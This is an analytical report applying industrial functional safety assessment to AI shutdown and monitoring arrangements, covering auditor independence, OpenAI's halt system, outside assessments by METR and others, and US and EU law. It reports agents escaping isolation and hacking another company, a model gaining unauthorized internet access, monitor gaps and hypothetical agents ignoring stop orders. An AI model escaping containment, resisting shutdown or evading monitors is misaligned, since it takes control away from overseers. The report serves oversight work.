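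**Re-checks** don't have to cover every report. If an assessor writes ten false reports a year and a second assessor repeats a random 20% of all assessments, the chance that at least one of the ten is re-checked is about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Gujarat also kept re-checks after the experiment. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* mentions that the new guidelines require double-checking. A rival consultancy might gain from discrediting an auditor, but the colleges that did the re-checks in the experiment had nothing to gain because they could not compete for the same audits.

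Assessments are harder to re-check in functional safety. A second assessor can time the reactor's valve again in a few minutes, but has to repeat days of work to judge whether the hazard study was adequate. If the two assessors disagree about the study, they have no measurement to show who is right.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative by the economist David Rahman, in which the client secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. An accreditation body could give assessors the documents of an imaginary reactor in which the valve takes four seconds to close but the pressure allows only three. The share of assessors who notice would measure their skill better than a second opinion would, but it would be a weaker measure of their honesty, since no client is waiting for the verdict.

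**Publishing reports** would let engineers at other plants spot mistakes, and would expose a supplier that tried three assessors before finding a willing one. It may also help good assessors find work. In a companion study, the Gujarat researchers found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. India's 2025 national audit rules provide for random assignment and a public register of auditors, but not for publishing the reports. Two law students criticise this omission in *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article in Law and Other Things. For safety systems, a published summary could leave out details that would help an attacker.

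Publishing the conflict of interest is a poor substitute for publishing the report. According to Martin's summary of their article, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore think that investors can't properly allow for a conflict that an auditor discloses, and that disclosure may even make the auditor more biased.

**Liability** has the least direct evidence, because none of these studies tested it. Its effect depends on the chance of detection. If a false verdict would cost a consultancy €1 million but is discovered only once in 1,000 cases, the expected cost is €1,000, far less than a good client is worth. Auditors in Gujarat already risked losing their certificates, yet they falsely reported compliance in 29% of the readings. Liability can have a larger effect if it makes insurers and directors demand better checks, but it may also lead assessors to fill reports with disclaimers or refuse difficult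 projects.

**Assessment by the regulator's own staff** removes the client. The Gujarat researchers also tested more frequent inspections by the regulator. According to a grant summary on Grantome, these improved compliance modestly but at a high cost, because officials had to inspect and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up. Officials can also become too close to the companies they inspect. Short and colleagues cite research in which government inspectors with a long relationship gave companies the benefit of the doubt and imposed milder penalties.

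India's 2025 rules combine both systems. If an official's findings conflict with an auditor's, the official's report prevails, but the official must give written reasons and a senior civil servant must approve. The two students object that this merely replaces one opaque decision-maker with another.

For a SIL 3 or SIL 4 function, the most convincing combination is having someone outside the project appoint the assessor, paying a fixed fee that covers the work, and re-checking assessments at random. This is also closest to what worked in Gujarat, where the researchers estimated a cost of $1,300 per plant and a benefit of $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the re-checkers might begin to collude with the auditors over more than two years. For a familiar SIL 1 function, the extra administration would probably cost more than it is worth.

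### What independence costs in knowledge

The main objection to this is that the people who understand a system best usually work for its maker. They know which sensor gave trouble in the prototype and why somebody chose a five-second limit. An assessor a regulator sends for a week knows neither, and may write an honest report that misses the most important fault.

A fault gets into the report only if the assessor notices it and reports it. Suppose an engineer from the project has an 80% chance of noticing a slow valve but, under pressure to meet the start-up date, only a 60% chance of reporting it if they did. An outsider would have a 50% chance of noticing it and a 95% chance of reporting it if they did.

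Project engineer: 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%.

Outsider: 0.5 × 0.95 = 47.5%.

With these invented figures, the gain in honesty and the loss of knowledge cancel out. The balance shifts toward independence when the pressure is high and toward knowledge when the faults are hard to see.

One response is to use a mixed team in which the outsider decides the verdict. In this example, that could raise the chance to as much as 76% (0.8 × 0.95) if the engineer speaks openly and the outsider can follow the explanation.

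Training can also help outside assessors. In the factory audits, teams with more training found more violations, while teams with a returning member found fewer, even though that person knew the factory. Familiarity seems to have done more harm than good there. But an auditor needs little knowledge of a factory to notice a blocked fire exit, so the result may not hold for assessments of a complex control program.

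Duflo and colleagues accept part of the objection. They suggest assigning auditors for more than one year where understanding a client takes a long time. A single fixed term of, say, five years would give an assessor time to learn the system, and ruling out renewal would remove the incentive to please the client to win the next contract.

Another option is to recruit assessors who used to work for the maker. They bring the knowledge, but they may also share the maker's assumptions, have friends there and hope to return. A waiting period weakens these ties, but it also makes their knowledge less useful in a field that changes quickly.

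The objection is strongest for new technology, because IEC 61508 favours more independence when a design is novel, which is also when the fewest outsiders understand it. But the designers have little experience with it either. An outside assessor may need several months instead of days, and the project should budget and schedule for that.

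## Who now checks AI shutdown arrangements

An AI shutdown arrangement is the technical means, people and procedures that stop an AI system, and the way the model behaves when someone stops it. As of early December 2026, no law in force requires an independent assessor to judge whether this arrangement works for the most capable models. Developers check their own arrangements, and outsiders examine parts of them when invited.

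### How OpenAI stops a model

In November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central halt system that tracks the jobs in which OpenAI trains, tests and uses its models for research. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a limit of 35 seconds between the decision to stop a job and the end of the model's output.

A research job has to request all model output from an inference engine, the software that runs the model. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), describes how the halt uses these requests:

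1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model at work. If it finds a possible problem, it raises an alert or pauses the job, depending on the risk.
2. To stop the job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. When the job next requests output, the inference engine checks whether it still has permission to run.
4. The engine finds that the job has lost its permission, and refuses.

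The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the engine uses a temporary copy of the permissions. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

The halt works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into a program, because the engine refuses the program's requests. If Control Room fails, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the engine refuses all requests until Control Room is back. Many plants use the same principle in shutdown valves, which a spring closes when the air supply fails.

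Control Room covers all research jobs with frontier (most capable) models, and OpenAI is extending it to other research. Customers use a separate, more centralised system with its own means of taking a model offline. A successful test of Control Room would therefore be weak evidence that OpenAI could stop ChatGPT.

Whether a 35-second shutdown is fast enough depends on what the model is doing. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, mentions a research project in which OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on a mathematical problem. In 35 seconds, that many agents can do as much work as one agent does in about four days.

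The 35 seconds also start only once a person or the monitoring system decides to stop the job. On 20 September, before OpenAI announced Control Room, a research model gained limited, unauthorized access to the internet. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the job only after two and a half hours. A faster decision could have saved most of that time, whereas the 35 seconds needed to halt a job is less than half a percent of it.

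OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, promised to pause the activity unless staff could show within 30 minutes that an alert was false. If that rule applied to the September job, OpenAI missed its own limit by about two hours. An assessor of the reactor's feed valve would treat this much like a proof test done two years late. The equipment may be good, but people did not follow the procedure its safety depends on.

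OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause, and added blocks in two independent layers.

### Reviews between stages

Control Room is one of the safeguards that OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out on 18 November 2026. These safeguards change as a model moves from research to release.

| Stage | Use of the model | Main protection |
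|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Real work by OpenAI's staff, outside the isolation | The model's own trained behaviour, automatic filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Use by customers | The model's own trained behaviour, filters and investigations afterwards |

Before an OpenAI model moves to the next stage, a safety review must evaluate both the model and the safeguards. The step from research to internal deployment matters a lot because it gives the model access to the internet, OpenAI's source code and staff Slack messages. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI is prepared to stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is not good enough.

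An in-house Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and the OpenAI Foundation board's safety and security committee oversees them. IEC 61508 has three levels of independence for assessors: independent person, independent department and independent organisation. The advisory group can count as an independent department if its managers are separate from those who train the models. The committee is further from the daily work, but its members sit on the board of the foundation behind the company.

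OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that a company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a complete, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI says it is working towards this, so a reviewer today may have to judge a model from less than a full safety case.

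None of the outside assessments published by early December covers Control Room. The 35-second figure is OpenAI's own, just as the valve's four seconds would be the contractor's own figure if nobody else had timed it. Outside assessments do cover other parts of the arrangement, especially the monitoring that has to detect a problem before anyone can order a stop.

### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

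The first two assessments came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may not cooperate.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their isolation during a cybersecurity test and hacked systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and one from Redwood then spent six days working at OpenAI to find out how the agents had behaved. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice when the data proved too limited. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond the removals noted in the text.

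The second assessment tested the monitoring itself. According to *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), one person from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August. They could read the company's code, its internal documents and the instructions given to the monitor, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

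This amounts to roughly 30 person-days, compared with four to ten for a typical functional safety assessment. The access was also good by the standards of the process industry, where a supplier may refuse to show any code. But the assessors had an escort and had to use OpenAI's devices, which never left the building (Constantin, 2026, *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*).

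OpenAI chose the assessors by agreeing to give them access. METR's general policy is to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepts free use of their models. METR could publish its findings, but OpenAI removed some details. Removing details is reasonable when they describe a weakness that an attacker or a model could exploit. The full findings were in a 61-page report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff.

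The assessors found serious gaps in the monitoring. They estimated that between 75% and 94% of the agent activity from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring, and they found several weaknesses that nobody at OpenAI had reported. OpenAI says it has since corrected every weakness that affected the safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood have not checked this.

Their verdict therefore applies to the system as it was on 21 July, much as a functional safety assessment applies to the version of the program that the assessor examined. OpenAI now monitors all use of frontier models in research and by its own staff, according to 日本時事新聞. IEC 61511 would call for a further assessment after such a change, and OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on one.

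### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, publishes risk reports arguing that its models are safe enough to use. METR has reviewed several of them over the past year. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and a large amount of other unpublished data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This public disagreement on a point that mattered to Anthropic is useful evidence of METR's independence. If METR had endorsed everything, readers could not have told whether it was right or just too polite to disagree.

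Readers cannot check METR's reasoning very far, however. From METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to say how much was missing, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

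These reviews judge a written argument about risk. They most resemble stage 1 of IEC 61511, in which an assessor checks whether the hazard study is right, rather than the later stages, in which someone measures how quickly a valve responds.

In October Anthropic went further and announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the team's six members receive company laptops, office space, and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

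Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can remove information in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models work. METR may then say publicly whether it finds a removal justified. Setting the categories in advance is better than letting the company decide what is confidential after reading the report, because at that stage nobody knows which category could be used to hide an embarrassing finding.

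Anthropic also works with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Its conditions for evaluators include expertise and independence, and evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

### Four embedded assessors at OpenAI

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company, on terms that differ a lot between them.

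**Apollo Research**, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, sends six people for four months, or about 500 person-days. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists what they will examine, including whether training rewards a model for undermining its developers' control and whether anyone would notice the model's reasoning. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but cannot ask it to remove a finding for being unfavourable.

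**Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in detail:

- OpenAI pays no fee but covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.
- OpenAI has to approve the staff whom Transluce sends.
- Transluce may ask for more access, OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got.
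- Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete report.

The fourth condition matters for shutdown arrangements because a developer may most need to stop a model it has not released. The board committee would learn what Transluce found about such a model, but the public would not.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including problems the company's own tests missed. It sets its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

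Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Even so, someone who helps improve a training run is badly placed to judge it afterwards, just as an assessor who redesigns a reactor's trip setting is badly placed to assess it.

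Mowshowitz welcomes all four choices but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object to the narrow scopes and the rules about talking to staff. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's Slack messages.

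OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and can ask OpenAI to formally confirm what they have learned in conversation. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish the fact in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can publish that it refused.

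This rule is partly justified, because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But many serious faults first come up in conversation, and the engineer who mentions the reactor's new catalyst over lunch may not be on anyone's list.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, which funds it. It tests models from several developers, usually shortly before or after release, and publishes much of what it finds. The developers give it access voluntarily. For some tests, they switch off a model's safeguards so that the institute can measure what the model can do.

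*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute says this supports OpenAI's decision to give both models its highest rating for cyber risk. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), also from the institute, finds that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other oversight methods cannot yet fully replace monitoring this reasoning.

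The first report helps to show how much harm a halt may have to prevent, as the hazard study does for the reactor. The second casts doubt on one of the signals that would trigger a halt, but neither report tests a company's halt system.

### Where the assessors stand on the ladder

IEC 61508 does not apply to any of these arrangements. Its three levels of independence still offer a way to compare them.

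| Assessor | Level | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Department at most | Staff, budget and access |
| METR and Redwood, test of the monitoring | Organisation | The invitation, the devices and what they may publish |
| METR at Anthropic | Organisation | The invitation, and removals in agreed categories |
| Apollo Research | Organisation | The scope, the list of approved employees and requests for removals |
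| Transluce | Organisation | The choice of staff, further access and requests for removals |
| Goodfire | Organisation, but it also helps with the training | The scope |
| UK AI Security Institute | Organisation | Whether it gets access at all |

Every outside assessor of an AI developer meets the highest level of independence in IEC 61508, which would be enough for a SIL 4 function. The standard also gives assessors a separate right of access, whereas assessors of AI developers have only the access they negotiated.

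A nonprofit that works without a fee has a different conflict of interest from a paid assessor. It has no payment to lose, but the developer may not invite it back, and an evaluator of frontier models can do little without access to them. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests that someone other than the developer should choose the assessor, which does not happen in any of the assessments by private organisations.

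### What American law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and protects employees who report dangers. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The framework must describe how the company uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but the law does not require it to hire any. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement.

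New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. A failure to stop a dangerous model could well count as a reportable incident, so the state may learn about a bad shutdown arrangement after it has failed.

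Illinois is the first state to require an outside check. SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027, and large frontier developers must have an independent audit every year from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The value of such an audit will depend on what the auditor compares the company with. It may be closer to a functional safety audit than to an assessment. If a company promises "prompt" shutdown in its framework and the auditor checks only whether the company follows that framework, the company could pass without anyone measuring how long a shutdown takes. If the company promises shutdown within 35 seconds, the auditor can test that. Yearly audits could therefore give companies a reason to promise less.

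Congress has not passed a comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that were pending on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Particular feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
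| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to having the regulator's own staff do the assessment. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audits would remain.

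### What EU law requires

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. High-risk systems include those that help select job applicants, judge creditworthiness or run parts of the electricity, gas and water supply.

For most of these uses, the provider checks its own compliance. The main exception is biometrics, such as face recognition, where the provider needs a notified body unless it has fully followed harmonised standards or common specifications. If an AI system protects people from a product already covered by EU safety law, the provider usually follows the assessment procedure for that product.

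The rules were originally due to apply in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest.

Article 14 would not apply to Control Room in any case. The Act does not cover research and testing before a company puts an AI system or model on the market, and a general-purpose model is not a high-risk system just because it is powerful.

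Separate rules require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce risks to society as a whole. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply. It calls for qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a suitable evaluator.

OpenAI adopted its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, as a voluntary commitment, but the EU AI Act now makes some policy of this kind mandatory (Fortune, 2026). In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the EU code and the Californian law.

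The Machinery Regulation is stricter. From 20 January 2027, it requires a notified body to assess self-evolving safety components that use machine learning. If such a system is built into a machine, the notified body must assess that system but not the rest of the machine. For example, if a forklift truck stops when its camera recognises a person, and the recognition system uses machine learning and can change with experience, the maker cannot approve that system alone. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the requirement covers a network that stops learning before the truck goes on sale.

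The regulation covers AI that stops a machine, but not arrangements to stop an AI system in a data centre. The two EU laws also treat similar dangers differently. A maker may assess its own AI safety component for a gas network, but not one for a forklift. This difference has a historical reason, since machinery law had notified bodies long before the AI Act existed, but a reason based on risk is harder to find.

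### Proposals for an auditing profession

Outside testers used to examine mostly the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A model can do harm inside the company months earlier, as in the Hugging Face case, and the danger depends on the company's procedures as much as on the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The first two arguments resemble the case against owners who hold only one functional safety assessment, just before start-up.

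Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require evaluators inside the laboratories. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he also proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators could use this time for an assessment, and it is probably more time than most process plants give their assessors.

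Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access well, but a bank cannot choose its inspectors or ask them to leave. Anthropic invited METR and is bound to the arrangement only by its own promise.

Brundage and colleagues at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) have drawn up a plan for a profession of frontier AI auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit broadly, as outsiders verifying a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Such an audit would include much of what IEC 61511 calls an assessment.

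The plan has four AI assurance levels, which show how much confidence an audit can justify. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems with limited time and access, as in the better outside evaluations today. Levels 2 and 3 give auditors more time and access than level 1 and rely less on the company's word. At level 4, auditors check continuously, using methods meant to withstand deception by the company, so that even rival states could rely on the results in a treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

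These levels measure how far one can trust the person who says a function works as reliably as it must, whereas a SIL is the reliability required of the function. A weak halt system could receive a level 4 audit, which would give great confidence that the system is weak.

The levels also distinguish between outside assessors, which the independence ladder put on the same rung. METR's three weeks at OpenAI and Transluce's six-week pilot look like level 1. METR's team at Anthropic may come closer to level 2, because it has broader access and no fixed list of people to talk to.

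AI assessment is also starting to develop the standards and rules of a profession. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard on the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work, and Transluce will use it to document its own conditions. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. OpenAI has also announced support for two California bills: SB 813, on infrastructure for independent safety assessments, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors.

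### Objections

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The worry is that large companies ask for rules they can easily afford to follow but their smaller competitors cannot. Anthropic already has evaluators in its offices, so a law requiring them would cost it little extra.

New York's $500 million revenue threshold answers part of this concern, because it exempts small developers and a company above it can pay for an audit. But it doesn't help a company that is about to cross it, and large developers may still influence what auditors look for. Their influence would be greatest if the law adopted standards they had written. Amodei's interest in the plan is a good reason to read the details carefully, but it doesn't show that outside checks are useless.

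Evaluators can also be captured. In 2009 David Beim, a professor at Columbia University, reviewed bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that its inspectors deferred too much to the banks they supervised. People who share an office and the same daily problems come to see things alike. Embedded evaluators at AI companies face the same risk, perhaps to a greater degree, because many come from the same small community as the staff and may later want to work at these companies. A fixed term and a cooling-off period would help, though such limits usually mean losing some knowledge.

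Secrecy also makes these arrangements harder to check. Any outsider with access to a model or its training methods could leak them, and a full account of a monitoring system's weaknesses would help an attacker. Developers therefore have good reasons to remove some details from reports, but confidentiality can also hide a weak argument. A regulator or second evaluator who reads the complete report could tell which is happening without publishing anything. Transluce's arrangement partly provides this check, but the people who receive its complete report sit on the board of OpenAI's own foundation.

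The lack of agreed requirements may be the most practical problem. The assessor of the reactor's feed valve has a specification that sets a two-second limit and a hazard study that explains the limit. For a frontier model, nobody outside the company has set a maximum time to halt, a permitted failure rate or a list of situations in which the halt must work. An evaluator can measure whether Control Room takes 35 seconds, but has no standard for judging whether that is fast enough.

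## Applying functional safety assessment to an AI shutdown arrangement

A company can write its own requirements for stopping its AI systems and have an outside assessor judge both the requirements and the result. Suppose a hosting company uses 500 AI agents to update its customers' servers. The agents run on a model rented from an AI developer, and the developer replaces the model with a new version every month. The company and its numbers are fictitious, like the reactor.

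### The mechanism and the model

The agents can reach the servers only through a gateway, a program that renews each agent's permission once a minute. To stop the agents, the gateway stops renewing their permissions, and within a minute no agent can change anything. This mechanism contains no AI. An assessor can read the program, time the stop, and unplug a cable to see what happens when a part fails.

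The model's disposition to accept stopping is a separate matter. An agent that receives an instruction to stop may stop at once, finish the current update first, or carry on. This behaviour comes from training, not from a program an engineer wrote. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), a reprint of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, explains that the choice of training data replaces a formal specification. An assessor can't trace a model's behaviour to a requirement the way they can trace the reactor's 12 bar limit from document to document.

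The probability that the gateway fails can be multiplied by the probability that the model ignores an instruction to stop only if the two failures are independent. If the gateway fails in 1 of 500 demands and the model ignores the instruction in 1 of 10 cases, multiplying gives a combined failure rate of 1 in 5,000. But a model that has started spreading harmful updates may also be unusually likely to ignore instructions or to interfere with the gateway.

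The company should therefore meet its target with the mechanism alone and treat the model's cooperation as extra protection. TR 5469 has a category for such AI, which reduces risk further but whose failure is not critical to the accepted level of risk.

### The function, the safe state and the response time

Each agent updates two servers a minute, so a harmful update could reach 1,000 servers a minute. The company can restore 10,000 servers a day from its backups. If the damage goes beyond that, some customers, including hospitals, will be without their systems for more than a day. The company therefore has ten minutes from the first harmful update, and divides them like this:

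| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| An AI monitor detects the harmful update | 4 minutes |
| A duty engineer decides to stop the fleet | 3 minutes |
| The last permissions expire | 1 minute |
| Margin | 2 minutes |

The method is the same as for the reactor, and it shows why the company's promise of a fast halt is not enough. OpenAI's 35-second limit, for example, covers only the step after the decision to halt.

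The safe state is harder to define. A closed valve leaves the reactor safe, but an agent that stops halfway through an update may leave behind a server that won't start, and commands it has already sent may keep running. The specification therefore requires that no agent can send commands, that the gateway has cancelled those still waiting, and that every half-updated server has returned to its last working version. Under TR 5469, designers should similarly check that a system can reach a safe state from whatever condition it is in when the monitor detects a problem.

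### Setting a reliability target

Suppose the company expects to need a fleet-wide stop once in two years and will tolerate a failure to stop in time no more than once in 100 years. The permitted probability of failure on demand (PFD) is then:

0.01 per year / 0.5 per year = 0.02.

The target probability of failure on demand is 0.020, which is in the SIL 1 band. The company splits it among the three parts of the function, allowing 0.010 for the monitor, 0.008 for the duty engineer and 0.002 for the gateway.

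The same arithmetic applies, but the inputs are much weaker than at the reactor because nobody has decades of records of how often a fleet of agents needs stopping. If the true rate were five times a year, the permitted PFD would be 0.002. The function would also no longer count as low demand under IEC 61508, so the company would need a target for dangerous failures per hour instead.

An average failure rate can also hide a much higher rate among the stops needed for safety. Suppose the company stops agents 100 times, 98 times for routine maintenance and twice because they are doing harm. The agents obey every routine stop but ignore one of the other two. The failure rate is 1% overall, but 50% when the stop is needed for safety. Assessors should therefore check which situations a rate covers before comparing it with the target.

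The duty engineer's reliability is the hardest to support with numbers. Showing by tests alone that the engineer fails no more than eight times in 1,000 would take about 375 drills without a failure, or seven years of weekly drills. IEC accepts in its draft third edition that a person can be part of a safety-related system, but does not consider the related human factors in detail.

### Choosing the assessor

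A SIL 1 target alone would allow a colleague from outside the project to assess the design. However, a long outage at several hospitals could kill several people, and the function is new, complex and non-standard. Because of these factors together, IEC 61508 calls for an outside organisation to assess at least the hazard study.

The assessor also has to be independent of both the hosting company that built the stop mechanism and the developer that trained the model. Independence from the developer is easy to arrange, but access is difficult because the developer has no contract with the assessor and may not want to explain to every customer's assessor how it trained the model. The hosting company can ask for a right of access when it rents the model, but a small hosting company may not get one. The assessor would then have to judge the model without that access and say so in the verdict.

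The monitor also needs to be independent. If it runs on the same model as the agents, it may miss the same harmful updates. TR 5469 recommends that developers justify an AI monitor by how independent it is of the system it watches. It suggests using different teams, training data and types of AI so that the two systems are less likely to make the same mistake. The hosting company could rent its monitor from another developer, but the two developers may have trained their models on much of the same text.

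### What the standards say about AI

The assessor will look for a standard to assess the shutdown arrangement against. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chipmaker's blog post, says the second edition of IEC 61508 does not recommend AI above SIL 1. The table entry behind this summary is narrower. TR 5469 reproduces it as "artificial intelligence – fault correction", one item in a list of software design techniques. The second edition therefore doesn't clearly cover an AI monitor that watches other AI systems.

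TR 5469, published in 2024, divides AI technology into three classes.

| Class | Can existing methods make it safe enough? | Likely example at the hosting company |
|---|---|---|
| I | Yes, existing functional safety standards are sufficient | A simple alarm rule with limits that an engineer chose |
| II | Yes, but only with additional methods | A small trained program that flags unusual commands |
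| III | No known methods are sufficient | The model behind the agents, and a monitor of the same kind |

How a company uses the AI also matters. If the AI is outside the safety function and separated well enough not to affect it, the company can apply existing methods whatever the AI's class. The agents are a borderline case because they have no role in the gateway but can affect how often it has to act. TR 5469 gives a change in the demand rate as an example of an indirect effect, and states that no sufficient methods are known for class III AI with this kind of effect.

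Even complete separation is an assumption that somebody has to test. OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolation in July 2026, so an assessor can't accept as proof a diagram that shows the agents separated from the gateway.

The third edition of IEC 61508 will mention AI in its scope. The IEC draft of the general part covers class I AI, and class II when combined with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, it says only that companies can apply safety integrity levels to the hardware that runs the software. The draft of the software part lists all three classes without this condition, so the drafts do not fully agree.

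The same scope creates a gap for models that resist stopping. Companies must consider malevolent and unauthorised actions in the hazard study, but IEC otherwise sets no requirements for malevolent action arising from a security risk and refers to security standards instead. These provisions fit an intruder who breaks into the gateway. An agent that misuses permissions the hosting company gave it is neither an intruder nor an ordinary software fault, so the company has to make sure its safety and security teams don't each leave such misuse to the other.

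TS 22440 should help with the gateway. The scope given in *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body, includes using non-AI safety functions to protect a system that uses AI. A proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body, also covers, in general terms, how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. But the examples of how to apply TS 22440, in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, were still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026.

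UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, calls for the maker to provide a safety case and indicators that show during use whether its argument still holds. It does not prescribe a fixed number of tests. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) also recommends safety cases for AI, because they can cover issues that the existing standards leave out. But the company decides what to argue, so an independent assessor has to look for missing claims.

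### The five stages

The assessor can follow the stages of IEC 61511 with few changes. The table shows one invented finding at each.

| Stage | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hazard study and specification | Each agent can start three helpers, which the hazard study left out | The gateway limits all agents together to 1,000 server updates a minute |
| 2. Design | The agents have maintenance rights on the machine that runs the gateway | The company moves the gateway to a machine that no agent can reach |
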